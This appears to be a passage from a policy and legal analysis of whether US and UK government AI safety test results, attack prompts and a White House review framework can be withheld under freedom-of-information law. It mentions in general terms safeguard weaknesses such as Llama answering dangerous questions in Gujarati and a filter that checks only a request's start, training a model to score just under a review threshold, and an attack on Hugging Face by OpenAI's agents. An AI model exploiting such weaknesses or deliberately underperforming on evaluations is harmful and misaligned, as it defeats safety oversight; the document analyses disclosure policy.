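The White House has not publicly made a detailed security case for withholding the framework. The Next Web suggested the most likely argument, that skilled adversaries could learn from published rules what the government does and doesn't check. The strength of this argument depends on what kind of information is withheld.

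Attack methods are the clearest case for secrecy. If CAISI published the exact wording that defeated a model's safeguards, anyone could copy it immediately. Even a general description can be enough, since a reader who learns that Llama answered dangerous questions in Gujarati could try the same thing without any technical skill. The description loses most of its usefulness to attackers once the developer of a closed model fixes the weakness, but it may stay useful for years with an open-weight model such as Llama, because people will keep using unfixed copies.

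Testers can describe a weakness in general terms, such as poor protection in less common languages, without naming the language or giving the wording of the attack. This warns customers, although a determined attacker would probably try languages until one worked. If a weakness is easy to find from the description and impossible to repair, officials might reasonably publish only how serious it is.

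Scores are much less useful to an attacker. Knowing that a model solves 71% of a set of hacking challenges does not help anyone solve one. A criminal might use scores to choose which model to use in an attack, but could also try the models or read the developers' own results. UK AISI already publishes such scores for American models. Shortly before the American halt, it reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested for cyber abilities, based on 95 short tasks and longer simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Withholding similar American results protects very little when the British ones are public.

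Publishing a very high score for an unreleased model could alert a foreign intelligence service that a particular company's servers now hold something worth stealing. This is a sound reason to wait until launch to publish, but it largely disappears once people can use the model and see its abilities. It lasts longer for a model that the company never releases or gives only to a few partners.

CAISI's own reports make it harder to argue that cyber scores are too dangerous to publish. In July, it reported that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allowed it to help build working attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 described one test in more detail. UK AISI and CAISI gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any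 code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

A criminal could use these reports to choose a free, capable model that will comply with criminal requests. Officials evidently thought the benefit to defenders was worth that risk. They could argue that the leading American models deserve more caution because they are more dangerous, and the gap between zero and 20 supports that argument. But American companies monitor their closed models and can block users who misuse them, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. On balance, the security case for withholding scores looks no stronger for a released American model than for the Chinese models that CAISI reports on.

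It is less clear whether thresholds should be published. A precise one could help a developer more than an attacker. If a score of 60 triggered a review, a company whose model scored 61 could train it to do slightly worse on the government's tests while keeping most of its dangerous skills. That would be a serious problem in a mandatory scheme, but a company has less reason to cheat in a voluntary one because it can avoid review by not taking part.

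A threshold might also reveal what officials know about weak defences. If it were "can disable a regional water system", a hostile government would learn which systems the NSA thinks an AI model could break into. A threshold such as "more than 60% on test A" would reveal almost nothing if the test stayed classified, but publishing the number alone would bring only a small benefit because the public would not learn much either. A general description of the abilities that count, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help, would be more useful to developers and would reveal little about weak defences.

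Officials who want to keep the threshold secret may also feel they have to hide which models are covered. Suppose they announce that a model scoring 70% on a public hacking test is covered and that another scoring 62% is not. Anyone could then guess that the threshold corresponds to a public score between the two, and each new announcement would narrow the range. The guess would be rough, because the public and classified tests differ. Whether that justifies hiding the list depends on how much harm a rough guess would do, and the examples above suggest that it would usually do little.

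The case for secrecy is weakest for procedures. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which agencies review a model, how long they take, how a company can dispute a decision, or how officials choose trusted partners, but developers and customers could use this information. Some details about protecting the models would help a thief, such as where the government stores them and how its staff log in, but officials could remove those from the framework and publish the rest. The leaked information that storage is secure and that staff keep logs does no obvious harm.

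### American testers first

In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to the *Politico* report cited by Kelly, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. It covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

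If that was already the policy, it had not stopped UK AISI from testing several American models before release. American agencies may have finished their reviews quickly in those cases or applied the policy less strictly.

Later access could delay UK AISI's reports and reduce their number, even though the request did not prohibit the institute from publishing. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after launch. A further delay of 17 days, about as long as the September interruption, would have made that 42 days. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the developer released the model immediately afterwards, British testers would have no time with it before launch. They could test the public version, but its safeguards might hide some of the model's capabilities, and any warning to the developer would come too late for the first users.

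The framework could make such delays routine, because American officials help choose the trusted partners who get a covered model early. It was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify. When Axios asked, the British government did not respond and the European Union declined to comment. A British institute that needed American approval for early access might also hesitate to publish something that embarrassed an American company, even if nobody asked it to stay silent.

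The UK has continued to publish its test results so far. UK AISI released its findings on GPT-6 Astra less than a week after the models covered by the request came out. Its December research on monitoring included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had again received at least one new American model before launch and was able to publish the results.

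## Trade secrets and other exemptions under US freedom-of-information law

Anyone can request an unpublished CAISI test report under the US Freedom of Information Act (US FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. An instruction to stop publishing reports, such as the one CAISI reportedly received in June 2026, is not an exemption, so it does not by itself justify refusing a request. But several exemptions could cover parts of an AI test report, and the law is least clear about the government's own scores, which most people would want to read.

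### How a request works

A requester writes to the agency and describes the records, but does not have to give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to reply. Its staff search their files and email, then decide whether an exemption covers anything they have found. A requester can ask for faster processing by showing a "compelling need", for instance that their main activity is informing the public and that the public urgently needs the information. The agency has ten days to decide whether to grant faster processing.

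Agencies often miss these deadlines. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple request. After a delay that long, a test report might well describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

If only part of a document is exempt, officials should black out that part and release the rest, unless they cannot reasonably separate the two. To withhold the exempt part, they also need to foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

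A requester whose request is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. In court, the agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify it. Courts usually read the Act broadly and its exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a 2022 case.

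The Act applies only to records, so if an official describes a test result in a meeting and writes nothing down, there is no record of that conversation to request. It also does not cover the president's closest advisers. If CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, as two former officials told the Associated Press, some findings may never appear in a document that the public can request.

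### Companies' secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained "from a person", a term that includes companies. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption explains the case law, mainly decisions up to the end of 2022.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product. The court has held that facts about how an airbag performs do not qualify. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, health and safety data from clinical studies did not qualify either, because they had little to do with how a company made its product. A score on a hacking test describes how a finished model performs, so it is more like the airbag data than a product design. The model's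 code is a much stronger candidate, since *Exemption 4*, a set of training slides by Pollack, Quintero and McCall (2024), gives program code and design specifications as examples of trade secrets.

Information that is not a trade secret can still qualify as confidential commercial information. The company must have a commercial interest in it, and wanting to avoid embarrassment is not enough. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit added that the information must be commercial in itself, so an agency can't treat an ordinary fact as commercial just because its release would cost the company money.

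The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. Since 1974, courts had generally asked whether disclosure would substantially harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get information in the future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper wanted Agriculture Department data about shops that accept food stamps. The Court rejected the competitive-harm test because it appeared nowhere in the Act. It held that commercial information is confidential "at least" where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

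For information to count as confidential, its owner must have kept it private. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised secrecy. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C. has treated the lack of a promise as one factor among several, while some other judges have assumed that a promise is necessary. The promise can be implied. If the agency said in advance that it would publish the information, the company generally can't claim that it was confidential.

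The wording of a testing agreement therefore matters long after the test. NIST has said CAISI's memoranda provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", which a judge could easily treat as an assurance of privacy. If a memorandum also reserved CAISI's right to publish a summary, the developer would have trouble arguing that the summary was confidential.

*Argus Leader* probably changed less for voluntary testing than for other dealings between companies and government. Since 1992, the D.C. Circuit had protected commercial information that a company gave the government voluntarily and did not customarily release to the public. The developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so their information would have had strong protection even before the 2019 decision.

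A developer still needs evidence that it kept the information secret. Judges look for confidentiality markings, nondisclosure agreements and limits on which employees could see the information, and they expect a sworn statement with specific facts. The developer can't claim secrecy for a figure it has published in its system card.

Courts also disagree about what harm an agency must foresee. The D.C. trial court and the federal appeals court in New York look for harm to the company's commercial interests. A federal court in California held that the loss of secrecy is enough. On that reading, the requirement to foresee harm adds very little, because disclosing secret information always ends its secrecy.

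The argument about commercial harm can succeed. In August 2026, a court let the Agriculture Department withhold documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a climate-friendly beef label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court found that competitive harm was reasonably foreseeable. Washington judges have also given weight to the risk that companies will stop sharing information. That argument suits CAISI well because a developer can decline to share its next model. But the agency has to be specific. In 2022, a judge accepted that the Federal Communications Commission could reasonably fear companies would become less candid, but found its account of competitive harm too vague to win the case at that stage.

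Most exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act largely removes that choice for company information by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose it without legal authorisation. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency must generally withhold any company information that the exemption covers. *Argus Leader* has since widened Exemption 4, and it is no longer clear that the Act covers everything in it.

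The uncertainty gives officials a reason to withhold borderline passages, because they could be prosecuted for releasing too much, while withholding too much exposes the agency to a lawsuit from the requester. The company can also sue to block a release it thinks would be unlawful.

### Statutes that require secrecy

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted under it, including laws on tax returns, census data and the locations of caves. The National Security Agency (NSA) has its own secrecy law, which courts have read as covering almost any information about its activities. A finding from the NSA's classified tests would therefore be far harder to obtain than one from CAISI's unclassified work, even if both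 measured the same ability.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats. It gives them some protection from lawsuits and directs agencies to withhold the threat information that companies share. This information can include a software vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. If a developer told CAISI how hackers had got past its model's safeguards, the description might qualify.

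As of July 2026, the Department of Justice's list had no entry for this law. The list includes only statutes that a court has considered under Exemption 3, so the omission doesn't mean that a judge would reject the law, but the government has little precedent to cite when it relies on it.

Congress has also repeatedly let the law come close to expiring. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and its latest extension ran to 30 September 2026. In August, the Senate passed a bill that would extend it until 11 December. The law continues to protect information that companies shared before it expires, so a lapse would mainly affect what they share afterwards.

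The statute on cooperative research agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, deals more directly with test results. It forbids a federal laboratory to disclose confidential information its partner supplies. The laboratory may also protect information the research itself produces for up to five years, if that information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied it.

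This second rule fills a gap in Exemption 4. Suppose government scientists and a battery company test a new battery together, and the scientists measure how long it lasts. The measurement might not count as information obtained from the company, because the government produced it. Under the research statute, the government laboratory can treat it as if the company had supplied it.

It is uncertain whether CAISI could use this rule for frontier models, because its agreements with developers are memoranda of understanding. The statute defines a cooperative research agreement by what each side contributes to the research, so an agreement's title may not determine whether it qualifies. A government lawyer could argue that the developer contributes a model and engineers, CAISI contributes staff and computers, and together they study how to measure risk. A requester could reply that checking a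 company's product for dangers is different from developing something with the company. Even if the rule applied, it would allow CAISI to keep the results secret but not require it to.

### Classified records and internal advice

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. Judges can review the classification but usually defer to officials about the damage disclosure would likely cause. Executive Order 14409 requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, so most records of those tests would probably fall under this exemption.

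The 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official involved. A report that was unclassified when CAISI finished it could therefore become classified before a requester received it, though the government would have to show that it had followed the procedure.

Exemption 5 protects certain documents that pass within or between agencies. It includes a privilege for deliberation, which is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision. This privilege covers opinions and recommendations more readily than facts, and it does not normally cover the final policy. Exemption 5 also protects confidential legal advice and confidential communications with the president and senior White House advisers.

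Exemption 5 includes a limited privilege for commercial information that the government itself creates. CAISI might try to use it to withhold test scores, since it would not have to show that the scores came from a company. But the Supreme Court recognised this privilege in a 1979 case and described it in terms of information created while awarding a contract, and an agency testing a model for dangers has no contract price to protect.

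### An imagined CAISI report

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and writes a 20-page unclassified report. Two pages describe the model's architecture as the developer explained it, ten give CAISI's scores, and five reproduce the prompts that got past the safeguards. In the last three, CAISI advises the Commerce Department to ask the company to delay the launch. A journalist requests the report a month after the model comes out.

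CAISI could almost certainly withhold the architecture pages under Exemption 4. The information came from the company, has commercial value and relates directly to how the company makes its product. The Trade Secrets Act would probably bar CAISI from releasing them. The developer's case would be weaker only for details it had already published or discussed freely with outsiders.

The scores are much harder, because courts have reached different results when government staff examined a company's product.

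| Case | What government staff produced | Did it count as obtained from the company? |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969) | Results of tests on hearing aids | No |
| *Gulf & Western v. United States* (1979) | An audit report containing a contractor's information | Yes, for that information |
| *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999) | An audit that went beyond summarising outside information | No |
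| *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004) | Inspectors' observations of raisins at a plant | Yes |
| *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2021, upheld 2023) | Comments that included an aircraft maker's information | Yes |

The journalist would rely on the hearing-aid case, in which the Veterans Administration used its own staff, expertise and equipment. The court reasoned that only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. CAISI could be in the same position if its staff wrote the questions, ran them and marked the answers, and the developer supplied only the model.

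The developer would rely on the raisin case, in which a federal appeals court treated inspectors' records of the raisins' weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture as information from the company. One way to reconcile this with the hearing-aid decision is that the inspectors recorded properties the raisins already had, while the hearing-aid testers created new data through an experiment. An AI test looks more like an experiment, because the model's answers do not exist until someone asks the questions. But a judge could find this distinction too fine, since the data on sugar content also did not exist until someone measured it.

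The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in the aircraft case, so the case may matter most in Washington, where requesters can always bring a FOIA suit. The Federal Aviation Administration's comments included information from the manufacturer, and others could have used them to work out more of it. On this reasoning, a judge could order CAISI to release the fact that a model solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how the company built the model. The judge could still let CAISI withhold a list of the model's score, speed and computing cost at ten different settings, because a competitor might be able to use it to estimate the model's size.

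Even if the scores counted as the developer's information, CAISI would have to show that they were commercial and confidential. Showing that they were commercial might be easy, because customers care about performance. Confidentiality is less certain, because developers often publish their own scores on similar tests. A developer could answer that it chooses which results to publish and keeps the rest private. That argument would be stronger for a test of the model without safeguards, because the public could not repeat it after launch.

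CAISI could also try to withhold the report by arguing that its memorandum was really a cooperative research agreement, or that the report was still a draft and therefore part of a deliberation. The second argument would be stronger for a page on which staff discussed whether the results were reliable than for a finished table of scores.

The attack prompts are probably the most dangerous part of the report, but they fit Exemption 4 badly because government testers wrote them. CAISI could argue that the prompts reveal information the company gave it about how the safeguards work. If the developer or an outside research partner had supplied the prompts, Exemption 4 would be much easier to claim, and the 2015 information-sharing law would also fit better because it protects what others share with the government.

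US FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy withhold maps and data about stored explosives under an exemption for personnel rules, although it accepted that the security concern was real. It pointed out that the government could classify sensitive information or use another exemption. CAISI's safest course would therefore be to classify the most harmful prompts before anyone asked for them. It could leave the success rate and the general type of weakness unclassified, so the journalist could still learn, for example, that eight attacks in ten had worked.

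The advice to delay the launch is a typical case for Exemption 5 because it is a staff recommendation made before a decision. CAISI would still have to separate out facts that did not reveal its reasoning. The protection could end if the Commerce Department adopted the advice as its official explanation for the decision. If the department told a company to delay a launch "for the reasons in CAISI's report", both the company and the public would have a good argument for seeing those reasons.

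So the journalist might receive a report with two pages on the model's architecture blacked out, some of the scores visible, the prompts removed and most of the advice missing. Getting even this version could require a lawsuit, and a dispute about the scores could continue through an appeal long after the model had become obsolete.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The best-known current freedom-of-information case about frontier AI testing concerns the government's rules. On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four federal bodies. It asked for the text of the August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models, which companies were involved, and what legal authority the government relied on.

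The request included similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to coordinate with industry on software vulnerabilities. The request went to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the June directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline within ninety minutes.

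ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The reply did not grant faster processing or commit to any date, according to a declaration to the court (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group appealed to ONCD the next day and sued all four bodies on 1 September. The ordinary deadline of 20 working days had not quite passed, but the suit sought to enforce the request for faster processing, which has a shorter deadline.

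Protect Democracy (2026) filed a motion for a preliminary injunction with its complaint, asking for an order that a judge can make before deciding the whole case. It proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September. It argued that the matter was urgent because Congress had to decide whether to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, on which GOLD EAGLE depended. Developers were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so information about the framework could soon be out of date. The group also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and independent researchers had published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but outsiders could not tell whether the government's framework tested for that kind of behaviour.

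By 15 September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy had produced the first records, 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. According to Marcus, they revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in discussions of the framework. The records did not show what the framework required.

On the same day, the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy now asked for the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners that get early access, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer sought the names of all the companies that had joined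 either programme or that the government had invited or considered.

On 30 October, ONCD wrote that it was withholding all the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the decision came despite the September agreement. The letter and its Vaughn index covered all four defendants and listed 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government maintained that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

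| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Exemptions | Description or reason in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The framework |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and government lawyers |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Identify trusted partners, drawn from developers' confidential customer lists |

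Under Exemption 1, the letter warned of "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with a White House official's acknowledgement on 3 August that the framework was unclassified. The official, who had been asked about its contents, added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain classified passages that the official did not have in mind. If only some passages are classified, the government has to explain why it can't release the rest of the seven pages.

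The claim under Exemption 5 depends partly on whether the framework is final, because a finished policy is not normally part of a deliberation. The document is dated one day before the deadline, and the White House said it had met the deadline. The government could answer that the text was still a draft, which is how one press account described the version companies saw on 4 August. The government also relies on the privilege for presidential communications, which can sometimes protect a final document. But Exemption 5 is meant for documents within the government, so a judge may ask why officials could show the framework to companies and still claim the exemption.

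From the outside, Exemption 3 looks like the weakest ground for withholding the framework. The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects threat information that companies share, but the framework is a set of procedures that the government wrote. Even if some passages repeat what a developer had disclosed about a vulnerability, that would not obviously justify withholding all seven pages.

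Withholding the draft executive order is easier to defend. It dates from nine days before the president signed the final version, and Exemption 5 exists to protect exchanges such as discussing a draft with government lawyers. But the government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, which may be more revealing than the decision to withhold it. The index does not list a final document explaining that authority, if one exists.

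The case for withholding the partner lists is mixed. In 2015, the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect their business. The court treated the names as information from the companies even when they appeared in the government's internal emails. That decision helps ONCD, which says it derived the partners' names from customer lists that developers gave it.

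Two other decisions could help Protect Democracy. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit found that the Justice Department had not shown how contractors' names were commercial in themselves. In a 2021 case about oil refineries, the Washington trial court found that a refinery's application for an exemption from fuel rules came from the refinery, but the result of the application did not. By the same reasoning, a bank's name on a developer's customer list might come from the developer, while the decision to approve the bank as a trusted partner comes from the government. But releasing only the approvals would still reveal customers' names, so a judge could find that the two can't be separated.

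ONCD also has to explain how Exemptions 1 and 3 apply to the lists. Officials normally need a secure system to send classified information, and the recipients need clearance, so a judge might ask how officials sent the emails. A customer list also does not look much like information about a cyber threat. The government could argue that an enemy who knew which organisations had early access would know where to steal a model. This concern is serious but fits Exemption 1 better than the 2015 law.

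Although every record was withheld, the index showed that officials began sending developers lists of approved partners in late June, more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still sending them in mid-September. It also showed that the framework was seven pages long. It listed no document setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms, which Protect Democracy had also requested.

As of 6 November 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge could accept or reject them, or examine them by reading the 60 pages in private. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would not obtain any test findings, because it asked only about the programmes' rules, legal basis and trusted partners. NIST is also not a defendant. Someone who wanted to know how a particular model performed would have to send NIST a separate request for that report, and might be the first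 to ask a judge whether freedom-of-information law should treat an AI model more like a hearing aid or a raisin.

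## Confidentiality and access to records in the United Kingdom and the European Union

People in Britain and the European Union also have a right to request official records, including the results of government AI tests. In Britain, UK AISI runs voluntary tests. In the EU, testing falls to the European Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026. Neither body is specifically required to publish its test results, so outsiders may have to rely on what they can obtain by request.

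### Making a request in Britain

The UK FOI Act covers government departments. These include the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which UK AISI used to be part of, and the Cabinet Office, which it is part of now and which MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) describes as a ministerial department. In September 2024, someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost the public. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) shows that the department handled the request under the Act and released part of the information within a week. Parliament can leave a public body outside the Act, as it did in 2022 with a new research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but it has not done so for UK AISI.

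Anyone in the world can make a request without giving a reason, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. It must say whether it holds the information, then supply it or name an exemption. A requester who is refused can ask the department to reconsider, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and then appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the whole case again.

A few exemptions are absolute, so officials can refuse a request once they show that the information falls within one. The others are qualified, and officials can rely on them only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Court of Appeal has held that a tie favours disclosure. In 2025 the Supreme Court made refusals somewhat easier by letting authorities combine the public interests behind several qualified exemptions. This could matter for a test report that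 is slightly sensitive for commercial, diplomatic and security reasons, none of which would justify refusal alone.

Tribunals judge the public interest balance as it stood when the authority answered the request. If the Cabinet Office refuses a request for a test result a week before the model launches, the launch will not help the requester on appeal. A new request after the launch would probably work better.

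| Section | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? | Test material it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | National security | Yes | A working attack, or results on weapons |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and information they gave in confidence | Yes | Findings that CAISI shared with UK AISI |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers based on a test |
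| 36 | Frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | Yes | Notes of a candid meeting with a developer |
| 41 | Information that someone else gave in confidence | No, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence | A developer's account of its safeguards |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Details of a model's design, or a damaging score |

### Security and foreign relations

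Section 24 applies when secrecy is necessary to safeguard national security. A minister can certify this, and a requester can challenge the certificate only on narrow grounds. A general statement like UK AISI's, that its results "often contain sensitive material", would probably not be enough. The Cabinet Office would have to explain why the specific passage requested had to be kept secret.

Section 23 could be a bigger obstacle. Its exemption is absolute and covers information that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre. If a GCHQ analyst added a comment to one of UK AISI's reports, the Cabinet Office could withhold the comment even if it were harmless.

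Section 27 protects information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, which matters because UK AISI works closely with CAISI. An American journalist could not easily get around the US exemptions by asking the UK government for CAISI's scores. But to withhold UK AISI's own scores, the Cabinet Office would have to argue that releasing them would damage relations with the United States. It could point to the White House's request that American agencies test new models first, but it would need to show why publishing a score would worsen relations when UK AISI has already published many scores for American models.

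A tribunal case about tax officials' use of AI illustrates the kind of evidence that might be needed. Thomas Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research, suspected that staff at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) were writing letters with a chatbot, because some letters had American spellings or did not fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023, he asked how the team that checks these claims used language models. HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it, saying that doing so could harm tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the ICO, HMRC said that it should have refused to confirm or deny holding anything. The ICO accepted that uncertainty would help to deter fraud.

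The First-tier Tribunal disagreed in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). It said an authority has to identify the interest at risk, show that disclosure would cause it harm that is "real, actual or of substance", and assess how likely the harm is. The tribunal found that HMRC had not supported its claims with evidence, and gave weight to the public's interest in how government uses AI. It compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle. The tribunal ordered HMRC to say what information it held, and then either supply it to Elsbury or give its reasons for refusing.

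The case was about section 31, which protects law enforcement, but sections 27 and 43 use similar wording about harm. Other tribunals don't have to follow the decision, but it would still help someone asking about a model that UK AISI has said it tested, because the Cabinet Office could hardly refuse to confirm that it holds results. The position is less clear for unannounced tests. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

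### Policy-making and frank advice

Section 35 covers information about the making of government policy. Officials do not have to show that disclosure would cause harm, but they must weigh the public interest. The ICO has applied the section to technical assessments of AI, which suggests that requests for test results could also be refused.

The closest decision concerns AI tools for processing asylum claims. In April 2025 the Home Office published *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a summary of its pilots of one tool that summarises interviews and another that searches country policy information. Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, reports that the pilots found 9% of the interview summaries too flawed to use. Someone then asked for information about the evaluation of asylum tools, apparently these two. In June 2026 the ICO decided that the Home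 Office could withhold it under sections 35 and 41 (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Six months earlier, the ICO had reached a similar conclusion about the privacy assessments for a facial-matching project (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025).

A requester could distinguish UK AISI's work from both cases. The Home Office was assessing technology for its own use, so the assessments bore directly on what it would do next. UK AISI tests companies' products, cannot approve or ban them, and often isn't testing to inform a particular government decision. Section 35 also becomes narrower once the government has made a decision, because statistics that formed the background to it no longer count as policy-making. A table of scores might qualify as statistics, but advice to a minister on how to respond to them would not.

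Section 36 can apply where section 35 does not. In a government department, it depends on a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would discourage frank discussion or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. In December 2025 the ICO let DSIT rely on sections 36 and 43 to withhold material about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, after the department had released some of it. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) summarises the decision.

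The Cabinet Office could make a similar argument about its meetings with a developer, who might say less if the notes could become public. The argument is weaker for test scores, because a model's score does not depend on how frankly its developer talks. A minister could reply that UK AISI might lose access to the next model if a poor score were published. But the minister would need a more specific reason than a general fear, since developers have continued to work with the institute after several unflattering reports.

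### Why section 41 may not cover the testers' own results

Section 41 applies if the authority obtained the information from someone else and that person or another could sue successfully for breach of confidence if the authority released it. A developer's private explanation of how its safeguards work could easily meet both conditions. The exemption is absolute, but a court would not find a breach of confidence where the public interest justified disclosure, so a version of the public-interest test still applies.

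If UK AISI's staff write the questions, run the model and mark its answers, they have produced the score themselves and obtained only the model from the developer. This resembles the American dispute over whether test results count as information from the company, except that in Britain the information must have been obtained from someone else for an absolute exemption to apply. A promise of secrecy in the testing agreement would not change where the score came from, and a department cannot contract out of the Act.

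Some results would still reveal what the developer had said in confidence. Suppose the developer tells UK AISI that a filter checks only the first 2,000 words of a request, and the testers report that attacks work when the harmful part comes later. Readers could work out the filter's limit from that report. The Cabinet Office would have a good argument for withholding that passage under section 41, but a much weaker one for withholding the overall success rate.

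The same condition may help someone who wants to read the testing agreements. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's contract with Ryanair, a tribunal held that the council had not obtained the agreed terms from the airline, because both sides had negotiated them. By that reasoning, section 41 would not cover the clauses on publication and developer review in an agreement with UK AISI, though it might protect a technical appendix that the company wrote.

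The Cabinet Office would then probably turn to section 43, which covers information that could harm a company's commercial interests if disclosed, whoever produced it. A test score could qualify if officials showed that releasing it was likely to reduce the developer's sales. They would then have to weigh the public interest. Customers have a strong interest in knowing about a weakness in a product already on sale, and a weaker one if the company has not released the model and may still fix it.

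The Act also deals more directly with dangerous information than its American counterpart does. Section 38 exempts information whose release would endanger anyone's health or safety, and section 31 exempts information whose release would make crime harder to prevent. Both exemptions are qualified. Instructions for defeating a safeguard against biological weapons could fall under either, even if UK AISI's own staff wrote them and nobody had classified them.

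### The requests so far

There appears to be no published response to a request for UK AISI's test results or testing agreements, and no ICO or tribunal decision on one. The known requests concern related subjects. The person who made the first request about the San Francisco conference made a second, and DSIT then disclosed further information, according to its *FOI2024-00441* (2024). In 2026 the consultancy Valliance asked what had come of the government's memorandum with OpenAI, which is separate from the institute's testing. It learned that DSIT had run no trials under the memorandum in seven months, according to Lagonsin's *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (2026).

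A department might refuse a request for full test records because of cost, before considering any exemption. It can do so if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. DSIT used this limit to refuse a request for ChatGPT records, because staff would have had to convert the exported files into a readable form. An AI test can produce thousands of pages of transcripts, so a request for "the table of results in the final report on model X" would have a better chance than a request for everything about the test.

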